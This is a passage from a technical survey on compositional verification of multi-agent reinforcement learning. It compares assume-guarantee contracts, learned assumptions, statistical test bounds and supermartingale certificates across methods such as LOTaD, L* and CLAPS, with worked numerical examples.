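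| Lower route: second blue press, after yellow | – | – | – | 0.02 | – |
| Lower route: throne | – | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The method first assigned the yellow plate on the upper route to the king, although only the knight can reach that plate at the start, by jumping over the walls. The optimiser could have reassigned the plate to the knight. But only the king can reach the throne, and its success rate of 0.55 there would have capped the success rate of the whole route, so the optimiser switched to the lower route.

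There it gave the red press and the first blue press to the knight, which solved both. It also briefly reversed the order of the two presses that open the last shared gate, without success. Finally, it gave another plate to the rook, which left the knight free for the second blue press, and the team completed the maze. This was one demonstration run with the policies from a single training run, so it illustrates how reassignment works but is little evidence of how reliable it is.

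### The comparison with other methods

Klukas and Neary compared their method with three others that also use task automata. The strongest of the three is LOTaD (Learning Optimal Task Decompositions), from *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* by Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025). LOTaD generates ten ways to divide a reward machine among the agents and uses a bandit algorithm to learn which works best, similar to the one Adalat and colleagues use for their safety profiles. All agents share one neural network, which receives the agent's current subtask as an input.

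Shah and colleagues used the other two methods as baselines in their own experiments. ATAD scores the possible divisions before training and keeps one of the best. The "monolithic" method gives every agent the whole task. LOTaD did better than both in all five test environments.

Klukas and Neary used three of these environments. In Cooperative Buttons, three agents press buttons to clear the way for one another. In Four Buttons, two agents press four buttons and must press yellow before red. In Asymmetric Advantages, two cooks in separate parts of a kitchen make soup in a shared pot. With the contracts, the teams succeeded in every final test in all three environments, for each of five training seeds. These tests do not prove a minimum success rate. The other methods were less reliable in some environments.

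The tests favoured the contracts in one respect, because their agents always took the action they rated best, while the other methods' agents sampled actions from their learned probabilities. The training budgets are also not directly comparable, because in Cooperative Buttons the other methods counted three steps each time the team of three moved once.

The comparison also left out the two environments in which Shah and colleagues' agents get in each other's way. In one, two cooks have to move around each other in a cramped kitchen. In the other, called Repairs, only one robot at a time may enter a dangerous area, so a robot that stays there after finishing its subtask blocks the next one. LOTaD deals with this by also showing each agent the team's overall progress and giving it a small reward when the team finishes. Without the progress information, LOTaD mostly failed at Repairs. An idle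 agent in the wrong place would also violate Klukas and Neary's assumption, so their results don't show how contracts would do in such environments.

A small timing test measured how long the training loop took, in seconds:

| Environment | Contracts | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Buttons | 1.1 | 10.2 to 10.8 |
| Four Buttons | 1.9 | 14.1 to 15.7 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 132 | 1,369 to 1,447 |

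The other methods took about 7 to 11 times as long. But the contract policies came from tabular Q-learning, while the other methods trained neural networks with PPO, which needs much more computation per step, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the contracts. It used three seeds and stopped after about 100,000 steps, 4 per cent of the budget for Cooperative Buttons in the main experiment. It measured the time for a given number of steps, not the time each method needs to reach a given success rate.

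In some environments, the teams with contracts took somewhat longer to complete the task. Klukas and Neary's agents carry out one event at a time, even when the events are unrelated. If two agents each need ten steps to reach different buttons, they take twenty steps instead of ten. LOTaD can let both agents move at once.

Klukas and Neary plan to let independent contracts run at the same time. The teammates would then no longer be idle, so each contract would have to state what a busy teammate may do.

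## Where do the assumptions come from?

Somebody has to choose the assumption about what a busy teammate may do. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling wrote theirs by hand, and Adalat and colleagues searched a library of candidates. The choice is difficult because a component's neighbours must satisfy whatever it assumes about them. A stronger assumption, which permits less, makes the component easier to train but its neighbours' guarantee harder to meet.

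### A cap on arriving cars

In the earlier one-way street example, cars drive from a western intersection to an eastern one. At every step, two cars join the western queue. The western light is green for this road only every second step, because it also serves a cross street. The eastern intersection can clear up to five cars per step. Both queues start empty and must stay at 20 cars or fewer for 100 steps.

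The contract caps the number of cars that may arrive in the east in a single step. The west guarantees the cap and the east assumes it.

| Cap | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | gains four cars every two steps but can release only three, so it overflows after about 40 steps | keeps up |
| 4 | releases all its cars at every green light | keeps up |
| 6 | releases all its cars at every green light | may receive six cars at every step and clear only five, so it overflows after about 20 steps |

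A cap of 3 is too low for the sender and a cap of 6 is too high for the receiver, but a cap of 4 suits both. Lowering the cap removes moves from the east's opponent in the east's local game, so the value of that game cannot fall. It also removes options from the western agent, so the value of the western agent's game cannot rise.

Sometimes no single cap works for both intersections. Suppose the east could clear only three cars per step. The west would need a cap of at least four, and the east a cap of at most three. The two intersections would still work well together, because the four cars arrive only every second step, so the east could clear three at once and the last one during the pause. The assumption "at most four cars, and none at the next step" would work for both, but expressing it requires a two-state automaton instead of a single number.

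When components depend on each other in a loop, the same condition is often both assumption and guarantee. In Kazemi and colleagues' ring of sixteen rooms, a room that starts below 21 degrees cannot meet its contract, because its neighbours may stay at 17 degrees almost all the time. The contract could instead require every room to start between 21 and 22 degrees and stay there as long as its neighbours do. This contract guarantees more, but it also assumes enough about the neighbours that a heater at 39.5 per cent of full power can meet it, since the next temperature is always between 21.04 and 21.96 degrees.

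### Learning an assumption with L*

Finding assumptions used to be difficult manual work, according to *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008). The paper describes a method, first published in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003), that automates the search when the components are finite-state and the properties are safety properties. Given a component $M$ that needs an assumption, its surroundings $E$ and a property $P$, the method looks for an assumption $A$ that satisfies both premises of the ordered rule, $\langle A \rangle\, M\, \langle P \rangle$ and $\langle \top \rangle\, E\, \langle A \rangle$.

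The assumption $A$ is a finite automaton that permits some sequences of events and forbids the rest. The search is for the *weakest assumption*, which permits every sequence under which $M$ cannot violate $P$ and forbids all others. This assumption depends on $M$ and $P$, but not on what $E$ does.

To find the assumption, Cobleigh and colleagues use L*, Angluin's algorithm for reconstructing an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether the automaton permits a given sequence of events. A model checker answers it by feeding the sequence to $M$ and checking whether $M$ can then violate $P$. L* records the answers in a table and assigns two sequences to the same state unless some continuation it has tried is permitted after one but not the other. Once every one-event extension of a known state leads to a known state, the table defines a candidate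 automaton.

The other kind of question asks whether the candidate is correct. The model checker answers it with two checks:

1. Does $M$ satisfy $P$ in all surroundings that satisfy the candidate? If not, the candidate is too weak, and the counterexample gives L* a sequence to forbid.
2. Does $E$ satisfy the candidate? If so, the rule proves $P$. If not, $E$ can produce a sequence that the candidate forbids, and the model checker feeds this sequence to $M$. If $M$ can then violate $P$, the system has a real violation. Otherwise the candidate is too strong, and L* has to permit the sequence.

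### A small run

Cobleigh and colleagues demonstrate the method on a communication channel with two components, Input and Output. Input accepts an item (*input*), passes it on (*send*) and waits for an acknowledgement (*ack*). Output receives the item (*send*), delivers it (*output*) and acknowledges it (*ack*). The property requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input. $M$ is Input, and the assumption concerns the events *send*, *output* and *ack*.

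The first table needs the answers for seven sequences. An *output* at the start violates the property because no item has come in. The three sequences that extend it also violate the property, since nothing can undo the first violation. The empty sequence, *send* alone and *ack* alone cause no violation. The first candidate therefore has a single state, which permits *send* and *ack* at any time and never permits *output*.

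This candidate fails the first check. If the surroundings acknowledge an item without delivering it, Input accepts a second item before the first has come out. The counterexample for L* is *send, ack*. An *ack* is harmless at the start but not after *send*, so L* needs a second state.

In the second candidate, *send* leads from the first state to the second, where *ack* is forbidden. From there, either *output* or another *send* leads back to the first state. Both checks succeed, which proves the property.

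If Output is replaced with a version that can accept several *send* events before it delivers anything, the second candidate fails the second check with the sequence *send, send, output*, because the second *send* leads back to the state that forbids *output*. But Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement in between, so this sequence cannot make Input violate the property, which means the candidate was too strong. L* goes through two more candidates and ends with the weakest assumption, which has four states and passes both checks.

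Cobleigh and colleagues also tried the method on part of the control software for K9, an experimental Mars rover, and found a real violation. The first three candidate assumptions, with one, two and three states, were too weak. The fourth had five states and passed the first check, but the second check produced a counterexample that revealed the violation. The method saved memory, since its largest search covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for checking the whole system directly. However, it took 8.6 seconds instead of 0.5 because it had to run the model checker many times.

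### When a suitable assumption always exists

A rule is *complete* if a suitable assumption exists whenever the system satisfies the property. The ordered rule is complete for safety properties of finite systems without probabilities, because the weakest assumption is suitable whenever the system satisfies $P$. By definition, $M$ satisfies $P$ under this assumption. $E$ must also satisfy it, since otherwise $E$ could produce a sequence that the assumption forbids, and $M$ could then violate $P$.

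Completeness also means that the search always ends with a correct answer. Each candidate has more states than the one before, so if the weakest assumption has $n$ states, L* proposes at most $n-1$ wrong candidates. The search often stops earlier, as it did for the original channel, because a simpler assumption is enough. But completeness does not limit the size of the assumption.

### Assumptions with probabilities

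In 2010, Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker extended the method to components that behave randomly (*Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*). Each assumption in their version combines an automaton with a probability, as in "with probability at least 0.8, a warning comes before any shutdown".

This example comes from a system in which a controller shuts down a device. The controller always issues the shutdown command, but sends a warning first only 80 per cent of the time. Without a warning, the device fails with probability 0.1. The property is that the device avoids failure with probability at least 0.98. The system meets this bound exactly, because the device fails with probability $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$.

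The first candidate from L* is "no shutdown ever occurs". The model checker computes that it would have to hold with probability 0.8, since the device would then receive an unexpected shutdown at most 20 per cent of the time. The controller always shuts the device down, so it satisfies the candidate with probability 0. The counterexample is a warning followed by a shutdown, which is harmless, so L* has to permit it. The second candidate forbids only a shutdown without a warning. It also has to hold with probability 0.8, and it does, so the property follows.

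If the requirement were 0.99, the first candidate would have to hold with probability 0.9. The counterexample would be the run without a warning, which has probability 0.2 and leads to failure with probability 0.02. The violation would be real, because 0.02 is more than the permitted 0.01.

Feng and colleagues' rule is incomplete, because one automaton with one probability cannot describe every random behaviour. Suppose the west sends a small, medium or large column of cars to the east, each with probability 1/3, and the east overflows with probability 0, 0.3 or 0.6 respectively. The overall probability of an overflow is 0.3. The assumption "with probability at least 2/3, the column is not large" allows the column to be medium whenever it is not large, so it proves only

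$$\tfrac23 \times 0.3 + \tfrac13 \times 0.6 = 0.4.$$

The assumption "With probability at least 1/3, the column is small" also gives 0.4, and every other combination of sizes gives a higher figure, so no assumption of this kind is enough to prove the true figure of 0.3.

When L* gets stuck, Feng and colleagues' method reports a lower and an upper bound on the satisfaction probability. For the lower bound, it computes how reliably the surroundings satisfy a candidate assumption and derives the probability this guarantees for the system. For the upper bound, it takes the surroundings' worst behaviour for the candidate and computes the whole system's satisfaction probability under that behaviour. For the three columns, the best lower bound is 0.6 and the upper bound is 0.7, the true value.

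Feng and colleagues tested 14 instances from three case studies and found a suitable assumption for each. The table gives the largest instance of one client-server variant and of the sensor network, and two instances of the consensus protocol, in which processes use random coin flips to agree on a value:

| Instance | States of the surroundings | States of the assumption | Seconds | Proven lower bound | Exact value |
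|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-server, 8 clients | 81 | 9 | 1,366.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Consensus, 2 processes | 113,569 | 10 | 108.4 | 0.988263 | 0.988263 |
| Consensus, 3 processes | 38,193 | 14 | 863.8 | 0.975040 | none within 24 hours |
| Network of 3 sensors | 10,662 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.903360 | 0.903360 |

The lower bound equalled the exact value wherever the exact value was available. But Feng and colleagues chose case studies that suited their rule, so the results don't show how often an assumption exists in general. In two of the 14 instances, learning and checking an assumption took less time than checking the whole system.

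### Weights instead of probabilities

In 2015, He and colleagues restored completeness with a richer kind of assumption. It is a copy of the surroundings in which each transition has a weight between its true probability and 1, so the weights of the transitions from a state may add up to more than 1. Overestimating probabilities cannot lower the calculated risk, so if the risk is acceptable with the weights, it is acceptable in the real system. The rule is trivially complete because the surroundings with their true probabilities are always a valid assumption.

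Their example has two identical nodes. When the system starts, each node needs a second step with probability 0.8, and this step fails with probability 0.1. Both nodes fail with probability $(0.8 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.0064$, and the limit is 0.01. The first assumption gives all of the first node's transitions a weight of 1. The calculated risk is then the second node's risk alone, 0.08, which is too high. The same run has a probability of only 0.0064 in the real system, so this is a false alarm, and the method has to lower one of the weights that caused it. With the true value of 0.1 for the first node's failure, and still a weight of 1 for needing the second step, the risk is

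$$1 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.008,$$

which is low enough. If the weights had to add up to 1, only the exact model of the first node would have worked.

When both used the same data structure, the method was faster than a direct check in 20 of 23 test instances. For the wireless network, it cut the time by at least 98 per cent in the three instances that violated their property. In the three that satisfied it, the change ranged from 30 per cent less time to 42 per cent more, and the models were slightly larger. A rough assumption is often enough to find a violation, but a proof may need a precise one. The method still saved 44 to 93 per cent of the time on the dining philosophers problem, where neighbours have to share resources, even though the property always held. For the consensus protocol, a direct check with a different data structure was much faster than either the method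 or the original direct check.

### Assumptions for a policy in training

These methods need a fixed model of each component, but a policy changes during training. Suppose L* derives an assumption for the eastern intersection while its policy clears five cars per step, so the assumption permits five arrivals per step. After further training, the agent gives more time to the cross street and clears only four. The west may still send five cars at every step, so the old assumption is no longer enough to protect the eastern queue. Retraining the west is less of a problem because the weakest assumption for the east does not depend on its surroundings, so only the second check has to run again.

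In reinforcement learning, there is often no model with which to answer L*'s membership queries. Each query is about whether a violation is possible on a given sequence, and a simulator can't rule one out even if the policy survives a thousand runs of that sequence. A single wrong answer can make L* learn the wrong automaton.

An alternative is to test whether *some* policy would survive the sequence. The result depends only on the dynamics, so training cannot change it, but the test does not account for the fact that a policy has to act before it knows how the sequence continues. Suppose the eastern agent has to set its light one step before a large column arrives from either the west or the south. A suitable setting exists for each sequence, so both queries would count as harmless, although no policy can handle both. Feng and colleagues face a similar problem, because several sequences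 that are harmless individually can exceed the permitted risk together. The backward computation of a shield avoids this error because it fixes the action before accounting for what may happen next.

### Assumptions about a neural network

If only one part of the system is learned, a designer can treat that part as the surroundings. $M$ and the weakest assumption then stay fixed however often the learned part changes. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within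 35 degrees of the line's direction. The network learned from labelled images, not by reinforcement learning.

$M$ consists of the controller and a simplified model of the plane, with positions and angles divided into ranges. Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked that $M$ is safe if all estimates are correct. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and computed the weakest assumption directly, by working backwards from the error states instead of using L*. With three ranges each for distance and direction, $M$ had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 101 ranges for distance, $M$ had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

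The assumption allows the network to make some errors. For example, if the plane is near one edge and pointing further outwards, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable. Two of those three are wrong, but all three make the controller turn the plane back.

The second check, whether the network satisfies the assumption, was not feasible because the network is too large and nobody has an exact model of the camera, the light and the weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore use the assumption as a *run-time monitor*, which reads the estimates and aborts the run if they violate it. The monitor does not have the plane's true position, so it uses a stricter assumption that refers only to estimates. A model checker confirmed that, with the monitor in place, the modelled plane never violates either safety property.

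The drawback is that the monitor may stop a plane that was in no danger. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's errors from 11,108 images and calculated the probability that the monitor would intervene. This probability approached 1 as runs got longer for both versions of the network they tested, but it rose much more slowly for the more accurate one.

They also suggest using the assumption in training, so that the network would have to learn only estimates that keep the plane safe, rather than exact ones. They left this to future work and did not test whether it produces a better network.

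### Changing contracts during training

Klukas and Neary change contracts only in part while policies train. After each round, their optimiser revises the required success probabilities, the rule for choosing the next event, and the choice of agents. The success probabilities involve the same trade-off as the cap on cars. A lower requirement for one event makes its policy easier to train but leaves less room for failure in the others. Their method also reuses a successful policy when the same agent must cause the same kind of event at another point in the task, but it trains and tests the policy again because the entry set may differ.

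Each contract's event, automaton and time limit stay fixed. The designer supplies the task automaton and the rule that links events to states, and together these determine the entry sets. The assumption that all other agents are idle also stays fixed. Klukas and Neary hope to relax these conditions. For now, a failed test in their method cannot lead to a new assumption about what the other agents may do.

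## How is a trained component's promise checked?

A composition theorem turns facts about single components into a fact about the whole system, but it does not establish the facts it starts from. Someone still has to check that each trained policy keeps its contract. The methods in this field offer four kinds of support for that:

- A *proof from a known model* covers every behaviour the model allows. Shields and certified profiles belong here, as does an exact calculation of a policy's worst-case value.
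- A *certificate* is a function found for one particular trained policy. If it meets certain conditions in every state, the policy succeeds with at least a stated probability. Checking the conditions also takes a model.
- A *statistical bound* comes from test runs. It gives a lower limit on the success probability under the tested conditions, together with a confidence level.
- An *observed success rate* is the share of test runs that succeeded, and nothing more.

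A conclusion about the whole system is only as well supported as the component with the weakest evidence. If eight intersections have proven values and the ninth has only an observed success rate, the product of the nine numbers is an estimate.

### What 128 successes prove

Klukas and Neary test each policy in 128 runs after every batch of training. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of runs would still show a 100 per cent success rate in about 28 per cent of these tests, since $0.99^{128}\approx 0.28$.

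Hoeffding's inequality, which Klukas and Neary mention as a way to quantify this uncertainty, limits how far an observed rate $\hat p$ is likely to exceed the true probability $p$ in $n$ independent runs:

$$\Pr(\hat p-p\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 with $n=128$ gives $\varepsilon\approx 0.108$. So the success probability is at least 0.892 with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that the procedure produces a false bound at most one time in twenty.

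The exact binomial method gives a much better result from the same runs. A policy with success probability $p$ passes all 128 with probability $p^{128}$. This is below 5 per cent for every $p$ under

$$0.05^{1/128}\approx 0.977,$$

so 0.977 is the lower bound. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to hold for any success probability, including those near one half, where the results of a test vary most.

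The difference grows with the required success probability. Certifying 0.99 with the exact method takes 299 runs without a failure, or 473 with one failure. With Hoeffding's inequality, it takes 14,979 runs without a failure. Neary and colleagues required 0.99 in the labyrinth and used 300 runs per policy, which would have been just enough under the exact method if none had failed.

These figures assume a single test of a finished policy. Suppose a policy's true success probability is just under 0.977 and stays there through ten more rounds of training, each followed by a test of 128 runs. Each test has about a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 40 per cent. A training loop that stops at the first test without a failure will therefore often stop too early. Freezing the policy and testing it once more with fresh runs corrects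 for this.

### The worst starting state

A contract for a subtask requires success from every state in the entry set, but a test draws its starting states from some distribution. A policy that fails once in a hundred runs may succeed when the robot starts from 99 of 100 positions in a doorway and always fail from the other one. Its average success probability is 0.99, but its lowest success probability from any position, which is what matters for the contract, is 0. If the previous policy always leaves the robot in the failing position, the chain of subtasks never succeeds.

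More runs from the same distribution would not solve this, because even a million would only confirm that the average is 0.99. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that their estimates are not certified worst-case probabilities, and that certification would require bounds that hold for the whole entry set at once.

If the entry set is small, one can test every state separately. For a hundred positions and a requirement of 0.99, this takes 757 runs without a failure per position, or 75,700 in total, for all hundred bounds to hold together with 95 per cent confidence. One can also start the test runs wherever the previous policy leaves the robot. The bound is then correct for this pair of policies, but retraining the first policy invalidates it. An entry set with infinitely many states needs an argument that connects neighbouring states, which a certificate provides.

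Neighbours raise the same problem as starting states. For example, the 1,000-run estimates by Kazemi and colleagues cover only the neighbours that took part in the runs, not the worst neighbour the contract permits.

### Two budgets to share

Suppose a chain has three subtasks, each with only one entry state, and we want 95 per cent confidence that the chain succeeds with a probability of at least 0.95. We can then accept failure in up to 5 per cent of runs, and up to a 5 per cent chance that any of the bounds is false because the test runs happened to go well.

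With equal shares, each subtask must again succeed with probability about 0.983, and each of the three bounds may be false with probability at most $0.05/3$. This takes 240 runs without a failure per subtask, or 720 in total. Nine subtasks would need 912 such runs each, or 8,208 in total. The shares can also be unequal, as they were in the labyrinth.

Testing the whole chain would take only 59 runs without a failure. Separate tests can come close to this if no run fails, because the probability that three tests of $n$ runs each all finish without a failure is $(p_1p_2p_3)^n$. With 59 runs per subtask, we can therefore conclude that the product is at least 0.95, but not that any single policy meets its own contract. The extra runs needed to check each contract make it possible to reuse a policy elsewhere, or to replace one policy and test only the new one.

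### A function that certifies a policy

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, certify neural policies for reach-avoid tasks, in which an agent has to reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one. Their certificate is a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, which four of the same researchers introduced in an earlier paper. It is a continuous function $V$ that assigns a number to every state and meets four conditions:

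- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, for some $\lambda>1$.
- Outside the target, wherever $V$ is at most $\lambda$, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

If such a function exists, the policy succeeds with a probability of at least $1-1/\lambda$ from every starting state.

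A small example shows why. A robot stands one step from its goal and two steps from the edge of a platform. At each step it moves towards the goal with probability 0.9 and slips towards the edge with probability 0.1. The following function meets the conditions with $\lambda=80$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$:

| Position | Goal | Start | One step nearer the edge | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0 | 1 | 9 | 80 |

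The expected next value is $0.9\times 0+0.1\times 9=0.9$ from the start and $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 80=8.9$ from the position nearer the edge, each 0.1 below the present value. The average of $V$ over all possible runs therefore begins at 1 and never rises. If more than one run in 80 reached the edge, those runs alone would push the average above 1. So the probability that the robot falls is at most 1/80, and the probability that it reaches its goal is at least 98.75 per cent, compared with a true value of 98.9 per cent.

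The steady decrease also means the robot can't wander around forever. $V$ starts at 1, loses 0.1 per step on average and can't go below 0, so a run takes at most ten steps on average. A certificate can therefore prove that something will eventually happen, even without a deadline, which test runs of limited length can't do in general.

Žikelić and colleagues also prove a better bound from the same kind of function by measuring its decrease as a factor $\gamma<1$ instead of a fixed amount. If the agent needs at least $N$ steps to reach an unsafe state, the failure probability is at most $\gamma^N/\lambda$, because the function's expected value has shrunk by a factor of $\gamma^N by then. With the step size of their test environment, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=100$, this raises the proven success probability from 99 to almost 99.9 per cent.

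### Checking infinitely many states

For a neural policy, $V$ is usually a neural network too, and nobody can check its conditions one state at a time. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, describe how a verifier does it with finitely many calculations. It divides the state space into cells and evaluates the expected next value only at the centre $\tilde x$ of each cell. To cover the rest of the cell, it demands a larger decrease than the certificate itself needs:

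$$\mathbb E\big[V(\text{next state from }\tilde x)\big]<V_{\min}(\tilde x)-\tau K,\qquad K=L_V\,L_f\,(L_\pi+1).$$

$V_{\min}$ is a lower bound on $V$ within the cell, and $\tau$ is the greatest distance from the cell's centre to any point in it. The constants $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast the certificate, the dynamics and the policy can change. If $K=5$ and $\tau=0.01$, for example, $V$ must fall by more than 0.05 from its lowest value in the cell. Halving the cell width would reduce this to 0.025 but, in two dimensions, quadruple the number of cells. The verifier also divides the random disturbances into cells and uses an upper bound for each.

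Training alternates with checking. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm produces the first policy. A learner then fits $V$, the verifier looks for states that violate the conditions, and the learner uses those states to adjust both $V$ and the policy. If the loop runs out of time, the policy may still be good, since the search may have missed a certificate or the network may be unable to represent one.

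Verification requires known dynamics, a known distribution of the disturbances, and a bounded state space. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Both papers consider a single controlled system without neighbours. For an intersection in the traffic grid, the expected decrease would have to hold for every neighbouring queue that the contract allows.

### Multiplying certificates along a task graph

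A certificate's bound holds from every starting state, including those that test runs miss, so certificates can be combined. Žikelić and colleagues translate a task into a graph without loops. Each node is a region, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to the next. The target of one edge is the starting region of the edges that follow it.

The CLAPS algorithm goes through the regions in order, beginning with a probability of 1 for the starting region. For each edge into a region, it searches for the highest probability it can certify and multiplies that by the probability already established for the previous region. It keeps the highest of these products. If a region's probability is already below the one required for the whole task, no edge leaving it can help, so the algorithm doesn't train policies for those edges.

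The test agent had to cross a square of nine rooms with walls while random noise disturbed each step. The earlier method could not certify anything without the division into subtasks, and the policy trained for the entire route sometimes hit a wall. After the division, nine edges passed within the limit of four hours each, with proven probabilities from 57.7 to 75.1 per cent. The best complete route had three edges, with probabilities of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, and Žikelić and colleagues report 33.0 per cent for the whole task.

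A proven success rate of one in three would be of little practical use. The true rate is probably much higher, because the simulated paths that Žikelić and colleagues plot for the three policies never touch a wall. To prove 95 per cent over three edges, each edge would need about 98.3 per cent. By the simple bound, $V$ would then have to rise from 1 in the starting region to about 59 at the walls, whereas a rise to 4 is enough for 75 per cent per edge.

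Badings and colleagues address this steepness. If the required probability is $\rho$, $V$ must rise from at most 1 to at least $1/(1-\rho)$, which is a million when $\rho$ is 99.9999 per cent. If it rises that much across a distance of 1, its Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999, and the cells have to be impractically small. They therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of $V$, which only has to rise to $\ln 10^6\approx 13.8$. The condition on the expected decrease becomes somewhat harder to meet, but the smaller constant matters more. They also calculate tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constants of neural networks and refine the grid only where a finer grid could help. They report consistently verifying success probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

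*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends certificates to omega-regular specifications, which include requirements such as "the queue clears again and again, forever". *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects certificates with the value functions that reinforcement learning already estimates.

### A map, a planner and learned models of the rooms

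When the dynamics are unknown, the verifier has no model to calculate with. The method in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) requires only a simulator of each room and a map showing which rooms connect. The paper's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse, where the layout is known but nobody can model every forklift and worker.

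For each room and each exit, the agent learns a policy for leaving through that exit without entering a bad state. At the same time, it learns a *latent model*, a small finite MDP that imitates the room. A neural network maps every real state to a latent state, and the policy takes only the latent state as input. Because the latent model is finite, a program can calculate exactly how well the policy performs in it.

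A planner then chooses an exit whenever the agent enters a room. It uses a second small MDP, whose states are the doors through which the agent can enter and whose actions are the exits. The probability of a successful crossing is the value calculated in the latent model. The planner has to take the entrance into account, because an exit that is easy to reach from one door may be dangerous to reach from another. The size of this planning problem depends on the map, not on the size of the rooms.

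All of this is only as good as the latent model. Delgrange and colleagues measure the error of one step with the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real room and the model give to any set of next latent states. Its average over the states the policy visits is the transition loss $L$. They prove that the value at the start of a run in the real room differs from the calculated one by at most

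$$\frac{L}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $1/\xi$ is the average length of a training episode.

They can't measure $L$ directly from the simulator, so they estimate an upper bound on it. At each sampled step, they record the probability the model gave to the latent state that came next. One minus the average of these probabilities is, apart from sampling error, at least $L$. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error margin of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence again requires 14,979 independent samples. But the estimate can be far too high. For example, if a room contains a fair coin and the model reproduces it perfectly, the true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5 because the model gives each outcome a probability of one half.

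Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in a version of the video game Doom, both with moving adversaries. The estimated losses were 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid world and 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom. With their planning discount factor of 0.99, even the smallest loss gives a bound of at least 32. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules out nothing in these experiments. Limiting the error to 0.05 with episodes of 100 steps would require a loss of at most 0.000005.

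The measured results say more about the models. The table shows some of them, with the observed probability of reaching the goal, the discounted value that the latent model predicted, and the discounted value in the real environment:

| Environment | Rooms | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 1 life point | 9 | 11 | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
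| Grid world, 3 life points | 9 | 11 | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid world, 7 life points | 49 | 47 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | 0.893 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | 14 | 0.780 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | 20 | 0.393 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In Doom, where the losses were lower, the predicted values are close to the measured ones. Delgrange and colleagues also call the grid-world predictions consistent with what they observed, but with three life points the predicted value is more than forty times the measured one.

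The method made the policies reusable. Four policies, one for each direction, served all the rooms of an environment, and the planner used them without retraining for more rooms or adversaries. A standard deep-learning agent trained on the whole nine-room grid struggled to learn the task. But the method's success rate in 49 rooms was under 3 per cent.

Reuse also brings back the problem of starting states, because the agent starts anywhere in a room during training but later enters through the particular doors the planner chooses. Another theorem extends the error bound to the whole map if training covered every state that the agent later visits in a room. The extended bound adds a term for errors in the model of the entrances and multiplies the rooms' losses by a constant of unspecified size.

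### The methods side by side

The table classifies the methods by the support they provide for a trained component or its model. Several combine this support with a composition theorem, which has its own conditions.

| Method | Support | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Brorholt and colleagues: ordered shields | proof from a known model | finite model that includes every possible behaviour; promises in an order without loops; an allowed action always left |
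| Adalat and colleagues: certified profiles | proof from a known model | finite model of the whole system; each agent can work out its own allowed actions |
| Kalagarla and colleagues: planning with contracts | proof from a known model | known probabilities; neither agent affects the other's state |
| Lavaei and colleagues: exact local values | proof from a known model | optimal opponent; a limit on the error from dividing states into cells |
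| Feng and colleagues, He and colleagues: learned assumptions | proof from a known model | fixed probabilistic model of every component |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues: assumption with a monitor | proof from a known model | correct model of everything except the network; runs may be aborted |
| Žikelić and colleagues, Badings and colleagues | certificate | known dynamics and noise; bounded state space; limits on how fast all functions change |
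| Delgrange and colleagues | statistical bound | simulator; independent samples; training that covers all later states |
| Kazemi and colleagues: minimax-Q | statistical bound in the experiments | covers the tested starts and the trained neighbours only |
| Neary and colleagues: labyrinth | observed success rate | random starts from the entry sets |
| Klukas and Neary | observed success rate | reachable entry states; all other agents idle |
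| Shah and colleagues: LOTaD | observed success rate | the tested environments |

Klukas and Neary could easily turn their rates into statistical bounds for the tested starting states by running one fresh test of each final policy.

### Watching the assumptions after deployment

Every entry in the table depends on conditions that may stop holding. A neighbour may break its promise, or someone may close a street that the model shows as open. Detecting when an assumption fails is useful because the contract then requires nothing of the component.

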